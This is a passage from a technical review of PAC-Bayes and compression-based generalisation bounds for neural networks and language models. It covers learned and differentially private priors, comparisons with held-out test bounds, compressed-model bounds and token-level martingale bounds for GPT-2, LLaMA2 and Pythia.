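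This also explains how half a million weights can have a divergence of only 5,144 nats. For a given posterior, the best λ is the average over all weights of the posterior variance plus the squared movement of the mean. Substituting this into the Gaussian formula leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σᵢ ln(λ/sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the posterior variance of weight i. At 0.011 nats per weight, the typical posterior variance is only about 2% below the prior's. Some weights may be much narrower than that, but most must be nearly as noisy as they were under the prior. Adding more weights of this kind costs almost nothing.

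In the 2017 experiment, the divergence still grew with the size of the network, but far more slowly than the number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy used all 55,000 images for both training and the bound, and their two networks with more than a million weights had bounds of 20.1% and 22.3%. A comparison table in Vashishtha's paper wrongly lists their method as splitting the data and giving vacuous bounds above a million weights.

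### Bounds that leave weight space

Vashishtha puts the prior on data distributions instead of weights. This prior is a Dirichlet process, which generates random probability distributions. Training a network on a random data distribution produces random weights, so the Dirichlet process also defines a prior over weights. Updating it with the training data defines a posterior over weights in the same way.

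No processing step can increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two weight distributions is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. But this upper bound is infinite for the kind of prior the paper recommends, because that prior gives zero probability to any exact image, while the posterior gives positive probability to every training image.

The paper avoids the infinity by dividing the images into 256 cells and comparing only the probabilities of the cells. Grouping images into cells is itself a processing step, so the resulting divergence is also at most the Dirichlet divergence. It is not guaranteed to be as large as the divergence between the weight distributions, which the theorem requires. The reported bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks on MNIST are therefore unproven. They also fail the same check as Than and Phan's, because the penalty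 would be no larger for a network that had memorised random labels. It depends only on how many images fall in each cell, and is 8.70 percentage points for all six networks.

Göring and colleagues take a sounder route. They split the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. They then build a very simple classifier from the last hidden layer of each extra network. It gives an image the most common label among the training images whose hidden-layer outputs are closest to its own. Three error rates go into the bound:

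- how often the simple classifier is wrong on the held-out part
- how often it disagrees with the extra network on the same images
- how often the extra network disagrees with the network trained on all the data, measured on separate images without labels.

The full network can only be wrong on an image if at least one of these things happens, so its test error is at most the sum of the three true rates. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. After allowing for sampling error, the bound was 12.4%, and the actual test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. These guarantees apply to the ordinary trained network. They cover tasks on which Pitas's weight-space bounds were vacuous or which Dziugaite and Roy did not attempt.

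They work because the held-out images are fresh, as in an ordinary test set, and a network that had memorised random labels would do badly on them. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't need the simple classifier. One could instead measure the extra network's error rate on the held-out images, which can never exceed the sum of the first two rates. The simple classifier makes the bound looser but helps show whether errors come from the hidden layer or from the final layer that takes its output.

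Göring and colleagues also used it to investigate why bounds based on noisy weights are often loose. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%, while the simple classifier still reached 84% using the same noisy hidden layer. The final layer therefore seems more sensitive to noise, and a posterior over all the weights has to be narrow enough to keep it accurate. They cite a PAC-Bayes bound of about 2.3% on ten-class MNIST, slightly below their own best result of 2.6%, and do not conclude that PAC-Bayes bounds must be loose.

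## Priors learned from part of the training data

Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds were loose mainly because there were thousands of nats of KL divergence between the posterior and a prior chosen without any data. The best prior depends on the unknown data distribution, so it cannot be computed, but the training examples contain information about that distribution. The PAC-Bayes theorem allows the prior to depend on some of the training examples, as long as the bound is evaluated on the rest.

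### Splitting the training set

Split the N training examples into a first part D₁ with m examples and a second part D₂ with the other N−m, and train the prior P on D₁ in any way. The examples in D₂ are independent of D₁, so they are independent of P too, and the proof works as before with D₂ as the training set. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the binary KL form:

L_test(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( L₂(Q) | c ), where c = [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(N−m)/δ) ] / (N−m).

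L₂(Q) is the error on D₂ alone. The bound holds for every Q at once, so we can still train the posterior on all N examples. The divergence should fall because P is closer to Q, but we divide it by N−m instead of N.

The earlier example of estimating a mean from 100 numbers shows both effects. The true mean is 1, and Q has variance 0.01 and is centred on the average of all 100 numbers. The first prior below is fixed, and each of the others has the variance that suits it best.

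| Prior | Average divergence (nats) | Numbers left | Divergence per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 2.313 | 100 | 0.0231 |
| Centred on the average of the first 50 | 0.347 | 50 | 0.0069 |
| Best prior given the first 50 | 0.203 | 50 | 0.0041 |
| Best prior without data | 0.347 | 100 | 0.0035 |

Only the first two priors are available in practice, since the other two require knowing the true mean. Learning the prior from half the numbers cuts the divergence by 85%, which more than offsets the smaller denominator. In general, learning the prior from data improves the bound only if the divergence falls by a larger fraction than the number of examples in the denominator.

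Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, worked out when this happens for the best possible priors. Given D₁, the lowest average divergence is the conditional mutual information I(w;D₂|D₁), which is what the weights reveal about D₂ to someone who already has D₁. For the linear bound, using D₁ helps on average if

I(w;D)/N − I(w;D₂|D₁)/(N−m) > b/β + m ln(1/δ) / ( N(N−m) ),

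where b is the expected error on D₂ minus the expected error on the whole training set.

In the table, the best prior without data beats the best prior given the first 50 numbers. The same is true whenever training treats all examples alike. Because the examples are independent, each adds at least as much information, given those before it, as the previous one did. The second half of the data therefore contributes at least half of the total information, and the left-hand side can't be positive.

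Some examples must therefore influence the weights more than others if learning is to improve on the ideal prior. Dziugaite and colleagues constructed such a case, a linear classifier trained on 100 examples with a learning rate that shrinks at every step, so that noise in the early examples has the largest effect. Even the best prior without data gives a linear bound of about 1.1, which is vacuous. With the best prior given the first 24 examples, the bound is about 0.15. (The paper prints a noise variance of 4, for which its formula gives only 0.32 in the first case. A variance of 1 gives 1.05, so the 4 is probably a misprint.)

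### Differentially private priors

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, found a way to use all N examples for both the prior and the bound. They require the method that chooses the prior to be ε-differentially private, which means that replacing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is small, the prior can reflect the data distribution but hardly depends on any individual example. With probability at least 1−δ, for every Q,

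kl( L_train(Q) ‖ L_test(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√N/δ) ]/N + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ)/2N ).

The last two terms account for the reuse of the data. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, they are equivalent to 6 extra nats of divergence at ε = 0.01, 283 nats at ε = 0.1 and 25,300 nats at ε = 1. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) uses a version in which the corresponding term is usually 2ε² per example, or 1,000 nats in total at ε = 0.1.

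One private method is to draw the prior's mean from the Gibbs distribution, proportional to P₀(w)e^(−L_D(w)/β) for some fixed starting distribution P₀. If the loss on each example varies by at most 1, a single draw is private with ε = 2/β. Reaching ε = 0.1 therefore requires β = 20, which gives each example a twentieth of the influence it has at β = 1. Each example then affects the prior much less than it would affect the weights in ordinary training.

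Nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution for a large network. Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each training step and approaches that distribution in the long run. They proved that the prior's mean only has to be close to a private one. However, as *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* points out, they had no guarantee for a run of finite length.

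*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a third option, which is to list the priors in advance and use a union bound to choose among them. Dziugaite and Roy chose their prior variance this way in 2017. This method works well for choosing one or two numbers, but not for choosing the centre of a distribution over a million weights.

### Tighter bounds from a head start

Dziugaite and colleagues applied data splitting to networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first centred the posterior on the weights found by ordinary training and predicted those weights with a second run on D₁ alone. Both runs started from the same weights and processed D₁ in the same order during the first pass. This brought the final weights much closer together, which suggests that most of the variability in training arises early. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the best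 bound was about 11%, compared with 46% in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues.

They also searched for the posterior that minimises the bound. For an MNIST network with two layers of 600 units, the results were:

| Share of data used for the prior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| 70% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The divergences are unreported, but one can estimate them by assuming that the error on the images used to compute the bound equals the test error. Under this assumption, the divergence falls from about 4,200 nats to about 15. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet had a bound of about 23% and a test error of about 20%, compared with 16% for ordinary training.

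*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* calls such bounds risk certificates. Its method trains the prior's mean on one part of the data in the ordinary way, minimises a PAC-Bayes bound to find the posterior, then evaluates the certificate on the other part. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, compared these certificates with the guarantee from a plain held-out test, which trains on D₁, counts the mistakes on D₂, and allows for sampling error. The table gives six of their fourteen comparisons, all at 96.5% confidence.

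| Network | Images in D₂ | Test error | Held-out test bound | PAC-Bayes certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 25,000 | 25.2% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 15,000 | 21.7% | 22.5% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 25,000 | 16.9% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 15,000 | 14.9% | 15.6% | 16.7% |

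(For CIFAR-10, Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated the held-out bounds with 30,000 and 18,000 images, as if the training set had 60,000. The correct numbers raise those bounds by about 0.1 percentage points at most.)

The MNIST certificates are far tighter than any bound in the 2017 experiment, and they cover ten classes instead of two. On CIFAR-10, using 70% of the images for the prior works better than using 50%, even though fewer images remain for the bound. If the error on the 15,000 images equals the test error, the certificate in the last row implies a divergence of at most about 8 nats, compared with the 34,500 nats contained in the labels of those images.

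### Better formulas or better priors?

In October 2025, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, tried to improve the bounds without learning the prior. One of their results is a simple upper limit on the binary KL inverse:

L_test(Q) ≤ L_train(Q) + c + √( 2c·L_train(Q) ).

They also found a way to minimise the binary KL form directly by gradient descent. Their best certificate on MNIST was 31.5%, which they reached with three different formulas after tuning the weight on the divergence in each. Dziugaite and colleagues obtained 30.3% in 2020, also without using data for the prior, so the choice of prior seems to matter much more than the formula.

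On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with 9,946 weights had a certificate of 73.8% and a divergence of about 2,550 nats. Larger networks of the kind used for the certificates in the table still gave vacuous bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues call theirs the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but given the 23% bound from 2020, this can be true only of priors that use no data.

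Prior knowledge can also come from a person. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, from October 2025, applies PAC-Bayes to the instructions given to a language model instead of its weights. The task was to recognise hate speech in online comments. An automated search for a prompt that minimised the bound used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model and at most 160 examples per prompt.

The prior is the probability that a language model gives to each prompt after reading some introductory text. The posterior is a single prompt, so the divergence is the negative natural log of that prompt's prior probability. The experiment compared priors with no introduction, a handwritten introduction that mentions hate speech classification, and an introduction that the search had optimised using successful prompts from an earlier run.

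| Introductory text | Divergence (nats) | Test error | Bound | Bound at 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 14.9% | 88.2% | 73.4% |
| Handwritten | 17.4 | 11.2% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Learned | 28.9 | 10.4% | 69.5% | 58.7% |

With the handwritten text, the search selected a short, predictable prompt, "Is this hate speech?". The error bound from only 160 examples is 46.8%, just below the 50% error rate of guessing. This bound uses the formula of García-Pérez and colleagues. The looser formula in the prompt paper gives 61%, and the binary KL form would give 37%.

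The learned introduction is harder to assess because the paper doesn't say whether the earlier run used separate examples. If it used the same ones, the theorem doesn't cover that row. The differences in test error are too small to rank the three priors, because the confidence intervals overlap.

### Does the prior do all the work?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that bounds with learned priors explain why deep networks generalise. Their argument has four steps:

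1. A PAC-Bayes bound is tight only if the prior gives enough probability to weights with low error.
2. For deep networks, no natural prior does this without data, so researchers learn one.
3. The learned prior already generalises well, and the posterior barely differs from it.
4. The small divergence therefore describes a minor adjustment. It doesn't explain why training the prior worked.

For most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest possible value depends only on how training errors are distributed under the prior. Redistributing any posterior's probability among weights with equal training error, in proportion to the prior, keeps the average training error the same and can't increase the KL divergence. The best posterior's density relative to the prior therefore depends on the weights only through their training error.

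The bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to classifiers with errors near the lowest, not on the prior's average error. Suppose that one classifier makes no mistakes on 500 training examples, another is wrong on half of them, and the prior gives each a probability of ½. The best posterior then has a bound of 6.2%. If the prior instead puts all its probability on a single classifier with a training error of 10%, the bound is 15.5%, even though its average error is lower.

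To show how demanding this is, Picard-Weibel and colleagues considered a guarantee of 1.5% error from 60,000 examples. They calculated that the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to networks with a training error below 1%. If the MNIST images fell into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and the prior labelled each cluster at random, the probability of an error below 1.65% would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, far below the required probability.

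This number depends heavily on the formula Picard-Weibel and colleagues chose, a form of Catoni's bound that behaves like the square-root form when errors are small. The binary KL form would work even with 400 clusters. The prior labels all of them correctly with probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which corresponds to a divergence of 921 nats and a bound of 1.54%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that the prior could be weaker if the bound were tighter. Their general result doesn't depend on this number.

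A prior need not express a belief. However, the general result shows that a bound can be tight on true labels and vacuous on random ones only if the prior favours networks that fit the true labels.

The second step is less well supported. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that the usual Gaussian priors become almost insensitive to the input in very wide and deep networks, which makes them poor guesses. But they accept that compression bounds work without a learned prior, which they credit to the idea of compression rather than to PAC-Bayes.

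The evidence for the third step is strong. García-Pérez and colleagues avoided learned priors for this reason, noting that on CIFAR-10 the posterior in the risk-certificate experiments had negligible divergence from the prior and performed no better. The procedure then amounts to a more complicated train–test split. It also gives a looser guarantee, since the held-out bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was a dataset of electricity prices, where the certificate was 22.3% and the held-out bound 22.9%.

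### What a held-out test can't do

One reply is that a PAC-Bayes posterior can learn from every example, whereas a held-out test requires keeping D₂ out of training. This matters most when data are scarce, but it helps only if learning from D₂ improves the posterior, which it didn't in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

A PAC-Bayes bound covers every posterior at once, so one can keep searching after seeing D₂. A held-out test covers only one network fixed in advance, but a union bound gives it much of the same freedom. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For the 15-layer network with 15,000 held-out images, this would raise the bound from 15.6% to about 16.2%, still below the PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.7%.

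Dziugaite and colleagues give a different defence. They agree that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and hold out a small part. But they argue that a held-out test shows that a network generalises but not why, whereas a bound with a learned prior can reveal something about training. Their experiments partly support this. They found that part of the data is enough to predict the final weights fairly well, so the rest of training changes them little. This stability helps explain why the later examples cause little overfitting, but not why the weights learned from the earlier ones work on new images, which is the question Picard-Weibel and colleagues ask.

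### Information from the second part only

A learned prior also changes what the divergence measures. The information in the whole dataset splits into two parts:

I(w;D) = I(w;D₁) + I(w;D₂|D₁).

The average divergence is at least the whole sum when the prior is fixed before seeing any data, but it can be as small as the second term when the prior is learned from D₁. Most of the information in the network's weights about the 60,000 MNIST images is then already in the prior, so the fall from about 4,200 to 15 nats doesn't mean that the weights contain only 15 nats of information about the images.

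In the message interpretation, the sender has already transmitted the labels in D₁, and sender and receiver have both trained the prior on them. The divergence is the number of additional bits needed to send the final weights. It excludes the bits used to send the labels in D₁, which Blier and Ollivier's sequential code includes.

With a learned prior, a small divergence is no longer evidence against memorisation. The divergence can even be zero for a network that has memorised most of its training data. Suppose the MNIST labels are random and a network memorises 42,000 of them, which takes 96,700 nats. If we use the resulting distribution as both prior and posterior, the divergence is zero. The bound is still correct because it includes the error on D₂, where the network gets about 90% of the other 18,000 labels wrong.

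A differentially private prior avoids this problem. The privacy terms limit how much the prior can depend on the training examples, so together with the divergence they still account for the whole dataset. Such a prior could have memorised the 42,000 labels only if ε was large, and a large ε would have loosened the bound.

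## Code length as the divergence, from image classifiers to language models

If a trained network can be compressed into a small file, the file's size can replace the KL divergence in the bound. The prior then needs no training data, and the bound can apply to an ordinary network with fixed weights. However, the bound applies to the compressed network, which may be much worse than the original.

### A prior from a code

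Zhou and colleagues start from a code that turns each network h into a string of ℓ(h) bits. They fix the code before seeing the data, along with a probability distribution m over the possible lengths. The prior is

P(h) = (1/Z) · m(ℓ(h)) · 2^(−ℓ(h)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, and different networks have different strings, so the networks with codes of length ℓ contribute at most m(ℓ) to Z. Adding up over all lengths gives Z ≤ 1.

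The posterior puts all its probability on one compressed network ĥ. Its divergence is therefore −ln P(ĥ), and

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ℓ(ĥ) ln 2 + ln( 1/m(ℓ(ĥ)) ).

The first term is the file size in nats, which is 5,678 for a file of 1 KiB (8,192 bits). The second term accounts for not knowing the length in advance. Zhou and colleagues treat all lengths up to 2⁷² bits as equally likely, which makes this term 50 nats. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* uses a prior for which this term is about 2 ln ℓ, or 18 nats for a 1 KiB file.

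When the posterior is a single network, this bound reduces to the union bound with unequal shares of δ. In Hinton and van Camp's terms, the file is the first part of a two-part message. The file must also include any setting chosen by looking at the data, but this adds little to its length. Choosing the best of eight combinations of settings adds three bits.

### Earning bits back from noise

A file often specifies the weights more precisely than the network needs. The format that Zhou and colleagues use lists the positions of the non-zero weights, a codebook of r allowed values, and the codebook index for each non-zero weight. Each index takes about log₂ r bits. If the network works equally well with a neighbouring value, some of those bits are unnecessary.

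To recover them, Zhou and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each non-zero weight, which makes the network stochastic again. They also replace each codebook value in the prior with a Gaussian centred on it. Where these Gaussians overlap, several files give prior probability to the same weights, so the divergence falls.

For example, suppose a codebook has two values and the noise has the same standard deviation in the prior and the posterior. If the values are far apart compared with the noise, there is no saving. If they are one standard deviation apart, each weight saves 0.58 nats. The most a weight can save is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the whole bit used to select its value.

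### From 350 KiB to 96.5%

Zhou and colleagues first compressed LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, after training it on MNIST. They set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero and rounded the rest to a codebook with 4-bit entries. For ImageNet they used MobileNet, a network designed to be small enough for phones. They removed 67% of its weights and rounded most of the others to 5 or 6 bits.

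| Dataset | Compressed size | Saving from noise | Effective size | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.1 KiB | 1.88 KiB | 6.23 KiB | 46% |
| ImageNet | 452 KiB | 102 KiB | 350 KiB | 96.5% |

The noise saves about 23% of the file in both cases. On ImageNet it also lowers the training accuracy from 67% to 65%.

The ImageNet figure is easy to reproduce. An effective size of 350 KiB is 2.87 million bits, or 1.99 million nats. Dividing by 1.28 million training images gives 1.55 nats per image, and the logarithmic terms are too small to matter. The training error is 35%, so the binary KL form asks for the largest p with kl(0.35‖p) ≤ 1.55. At p = 0.965,

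0.35 ln(0.35/0.965) + 0.65 ln(0.65/0.035) = −0.355 + 1.899 = 1.54,

which matches the published bound. Zhou and colleagues used a version of Catoni's form, which gives nearly the same value when one optimises its parameter. The square-root form would give 0.35 + √(1.55/2), or 123%, so this result would have been vacuous with a looser formula.

An error bound of 96.5% guarantees that the network is right on at least 3.5% of new images, 35 times the success rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The labels contain ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per image, so the network's 1.55 nats per image are too few to memorise every label. If an answer counts as right whenever the correct class is among the network's five best guesses, the error bound was 89%, compared with an error rate of 99.5% for random guessing.

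Zhou and colleagues estimate that compressing a network with 10% training error and 30% test error to about 30 KiB would give a sharp bound. At that size, the binary KL form of the bound gives a test error of at most 32%.

### Training in a random subspace

Pruning and rounding start from a network that someone has trained without regard to its size. The 2022 method in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* makes the network compressible from the start. It writes the weights as

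w = w₀ + Av,

where w₀ is a random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix, and v is a short list of d numbers. Training changes only v. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate w₀ and A, so the file needs to contain only v.

The method then rounds the entries of v to L learned levels and gives shorter codes to the more common levels. If H is the entropy of the level frequencies in bits, the file takes at most about

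dH + L(16 + log₂ d)

bits. The second term stores the levels and their frequencies. For MNIST, d was 1,000 and L was 7. Since H is at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, the file takes no more than about 3,000 bits, in line with the reported 0.38 KB. That is less storage than this paragraph and the previous one would need as plain text.

The table compares this method with pruning, using the same rounding and coding for both. In the last column, the starting weights were trained on another dataset instead of chosen at random.

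| Dataset | Numbers trained (d) | File (KB) | Bound | Bound with pruning | Bound from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 | 11.6% | 47.9% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 | 32.8% | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 | 58.2% | 100% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.1 | 94.6% | 99.9% | 81.3% |

None of these priors uses the dataset that the bound is about. The pretrained weights come from other data, so the theorem allows them, but the bound then covers only the learning after pretraining.

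On ImageNet the file shrank to 46.3 KB. The paper's text gives a bound of 94.1%, and its tables give 93.5%. Both improve on 96.5%, but the compressed network is much less accurate than Zhou and colleagues' network. Inverting the binary KL form of the bound implies that it misclassifies roughly three quarters of the training images, compared with 35% for theirs. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives a training error of about 32%.

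*Position* (2025) argues that a bound of this kind measures the quality of the compression scheme more than it explains the original network. In its audit, the KL divergence also stayed almost flat as the training set grew, probably because the file size is roughly d times a few bits and so hardly changes unless the search selects a different d. This is a fair objection to using the bound to explain the uncompressed network, but it does not affect the guarantee for the compressed one.

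The bounds from the compression experiments do reflect some differences between datasets and architectures. The error bound on CIFAR-10 was lower for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one with the same number of weights, about 500,000. When the experimenters shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions rely on, the convolutional network had the higher bound. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%, whatever the value of d.

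They also tested whether noisy training is necessary. On MNIST, the best bound was 11.55% with stochastic gradient descent and 11.20% when every step used the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network than in the table, the bounds were 74.7% and 75.3% respectively. Removing the noise makes little difference to the bound, at least for networks confined to a small subspace, although Achille and colleagues argued that noise in training lowers the information in the weights.

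One result goes against experience: the bounds favoured smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalise better.

### Unbounded losses in language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the token that came next, averaged over the text and measured in bits per token. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but the theorem requires a bounded loss.

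Clipping the loss, as McAllester does, gives a bound on the clipped loss only. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, changed the model's predictions instead. They mixed the predicted probability p with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p_smooth = (1 − α)p + α/V.

Prediction smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α). With V around 50,000 and α = 0.1, the maximum loss is 18.9 bits. Smoothing adds at most −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, to the loss on any token. A larger α lowers the maximum loss but makes good predictions worse. The best value depends on the model, and one can choose it after training as long as the file stores it.

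The bound then limits the true loss of the smoothed model, including its rare large mistakes.

### Whole documents as examples

The other obstacle is that the tokens in a text depend on one another, while the proof assumes independent examples. Lotfi and colleagues first solved this by counting each document as one example, since documents can be independent draws, and averaging the loss over its tokens.

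This leaves far fewer examples. The training set, OpenWebText, has over 9 billion tokens but only millions of documents, so the file has to be very small. Lotfi and colleagues developed SubLoRA to compress GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes SubLoRA as a hybrid of subspace training and LoRA, a technique that represents the change in a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA confines the entries of the thin matrices to a random subspace.

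The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound on the next-token error rate was 96.4%, or 58.3% when the correct token only had to be among the model's 100 best guesses.

The guarantee was non-vacuous, but the model was poor. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, so it typically gave the correct token about a seventieth of the probability that the normally trained model did. Lotfi and colleagues report that it often produced ungrammatical text. The bound for the normally trained model was 70.76 bits.

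Than and Phan object that nothing controls the relation between an original network and its modified version, so a tight bound on the modified network need not imply anything about the original. The objection is sound, even though their own bounds for unmodified networks don't hold. It is especially serious when the modified model can't write a correct sentence.

Lotfi and colleagues also compressed models with up to 849 million weights and concluded that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence for this is thin. The smallest model had the worst bound in bits per token, but the bounds ranged only from 11.95 to 12.12, and the bounds on the error rate showed no trend. The experiment does show that a model can have nearly seven times as many weights without having a worse bound.

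### Martingale bounds for tokens

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, the same group (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) then used martingales, the mathematics of fair games, to count every token as an example. A gambler may choose each bet after seeing the earlier results, so the bets are not independent. But if every bet is fair, the total winnings are unlikely to be far from zero.

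For a fixed model h, let the i-th "bet" be

Zᵢ = (expected loss on the next token, given the text so far) − (loss on the token that actually came next).

Whatever the earlier text was, the average of Zᵢ over possible next tokens is zero. Azuma's inequality therefore limits the sum of the Zᵢ just as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent terms. The rest of the proof is the union bound: model h gets a share P(h)·δ of the permitted failure probability. For m tokens and a loss with range Δ, the result is

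average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / 2m ).

The left-hand side of the bound differs from the usual test loss because it keeps the contexts from the training text and redraws only the token that follows each one. A model that memorised the training text would still do badly by this measure, because many contexts have several plausible continuations and the model would have learned only one of them. But the bound doesn't cover contexts absent from the training data.

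Lotfi and colleagues argued that the quantity is nevertheless meaningful by estimating it for four sizes of GPT-2 and comparing it with published results on other tasks. The correlation was 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity, another measure of prediction quality. This is weak support, because with only four models, any two quantities that both improve with size will correlate strongly.

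With billions of examples, the file no longer has to be tiny, so Lotfi and colleagues could take models that others had already trained, round the weights, and calculate a bound. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, they used versions with about two bits per weight and evaluated them on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
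| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

Guessing tokens uniformly at random gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary and 14.97 with LLaMA2's. Unlike the SubLoRA model, the rounded GPT-2 small generates good text. The bound holds for every model that the code can describe, so it applies to LLaMA2 even though Meta had not disclosed the training data.

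Within each family, the bound gets worse as the model grows. At exactly two bits per weight, the penalty on the error rate is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Subtracting these penalties from the bounds leaves training errors of about 41% and 38%. The larger model's slightly lower training error does not offset the penalty for a file ten times as long.

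Uniform guessing is a low standard for a language model, so Lotfi and colleagues also calculated bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. On OpenWebText, the bound was 10.5 bits for a chain that used one previous token. It rose to 15.3 with two tokens and 22.4 with four, because the tables of counts became too large. GPT-2 small's bound fell with more context, from 11.1 bits with one previous token to 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. Its bound therefore reflects more than the frequencies of neighbouring words.

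In another experiment, GPT-2 models were trained on number sequences, some of which followed simple rules while others were random. As the weights were rounded more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the regular ones. This agrees with the random-label experiments, in which networks that memorised noise were harder to compress.

Fixed contexts suit some applications, such as antibody design, where biologists propose changes to known sequences and so care about predictions that continue those sequences. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

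### Why the bound can improve with scale

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. For a given amount of computation, the lowest loss comes from using about 20 training tokens per weight. At this ratio, and with a fixed number of bits per weight, the divergence per token is the same for models of any size.

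They also replaced Azuma's inequality, which treats every token's loss as if it could vary over the whole range Δ. Theirs is related to an inequality by Freedman and uses how much the losses actually vary. It measures this variation against the loss that the model itself expects, so one can calculate it from the training data. If C is the divergence per token plus a negligible term, and losses are in nats, the bound is

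test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

Here "test loss" again means the expected loss on redrawn tokens. Σ measures the variation in the losses, √(2C) is the penalty for prediction smoothing, and the last term is the increase in loss from rounding the weights.

For a typical model with three bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues estimate C at about 1/9. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the four terms after the training loss are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 11. Azuma's inequality would add about 3.1 nats for the same C, before including the terms for smoothing and rounding.

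They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose developers released both the training data and versions saved during training. They rounded the weights to four bits and left out the largest model because it no longer worked after rounding. The bound was lower for larger models.

Much of this fall comes from the lower training loss of larger models. The gap also shrinks, but not by much. Finzi and colleagues fitted Σ as 0.27 + 8,337·N^(−0.54) for a model with N weights. At four bits per weight, going from 100 million to one billion weights lowers the term Σ√C from 0.25 to 0.14 nats. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), add up to about 2.0 nats and don't change.

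The gap will keep shrinking only if larger models need fewer bits per weight, and Finzi and colleagues argue that they do. Like Blier and Ollivier, they estimated the information in a model by subtracting its final loss on the training data from the length of the sequential code. The estimate grew roughly as 600,000·√N bits, where N is the number of weights. On this fit, a model with one billion weights holds 19 bits per weight, and one with 20 billion about 4. Four-bit rounding therefore gives a smaller code than this estimate for the models they tested, but the estimate would become smaller beyond about 20 billion weights.

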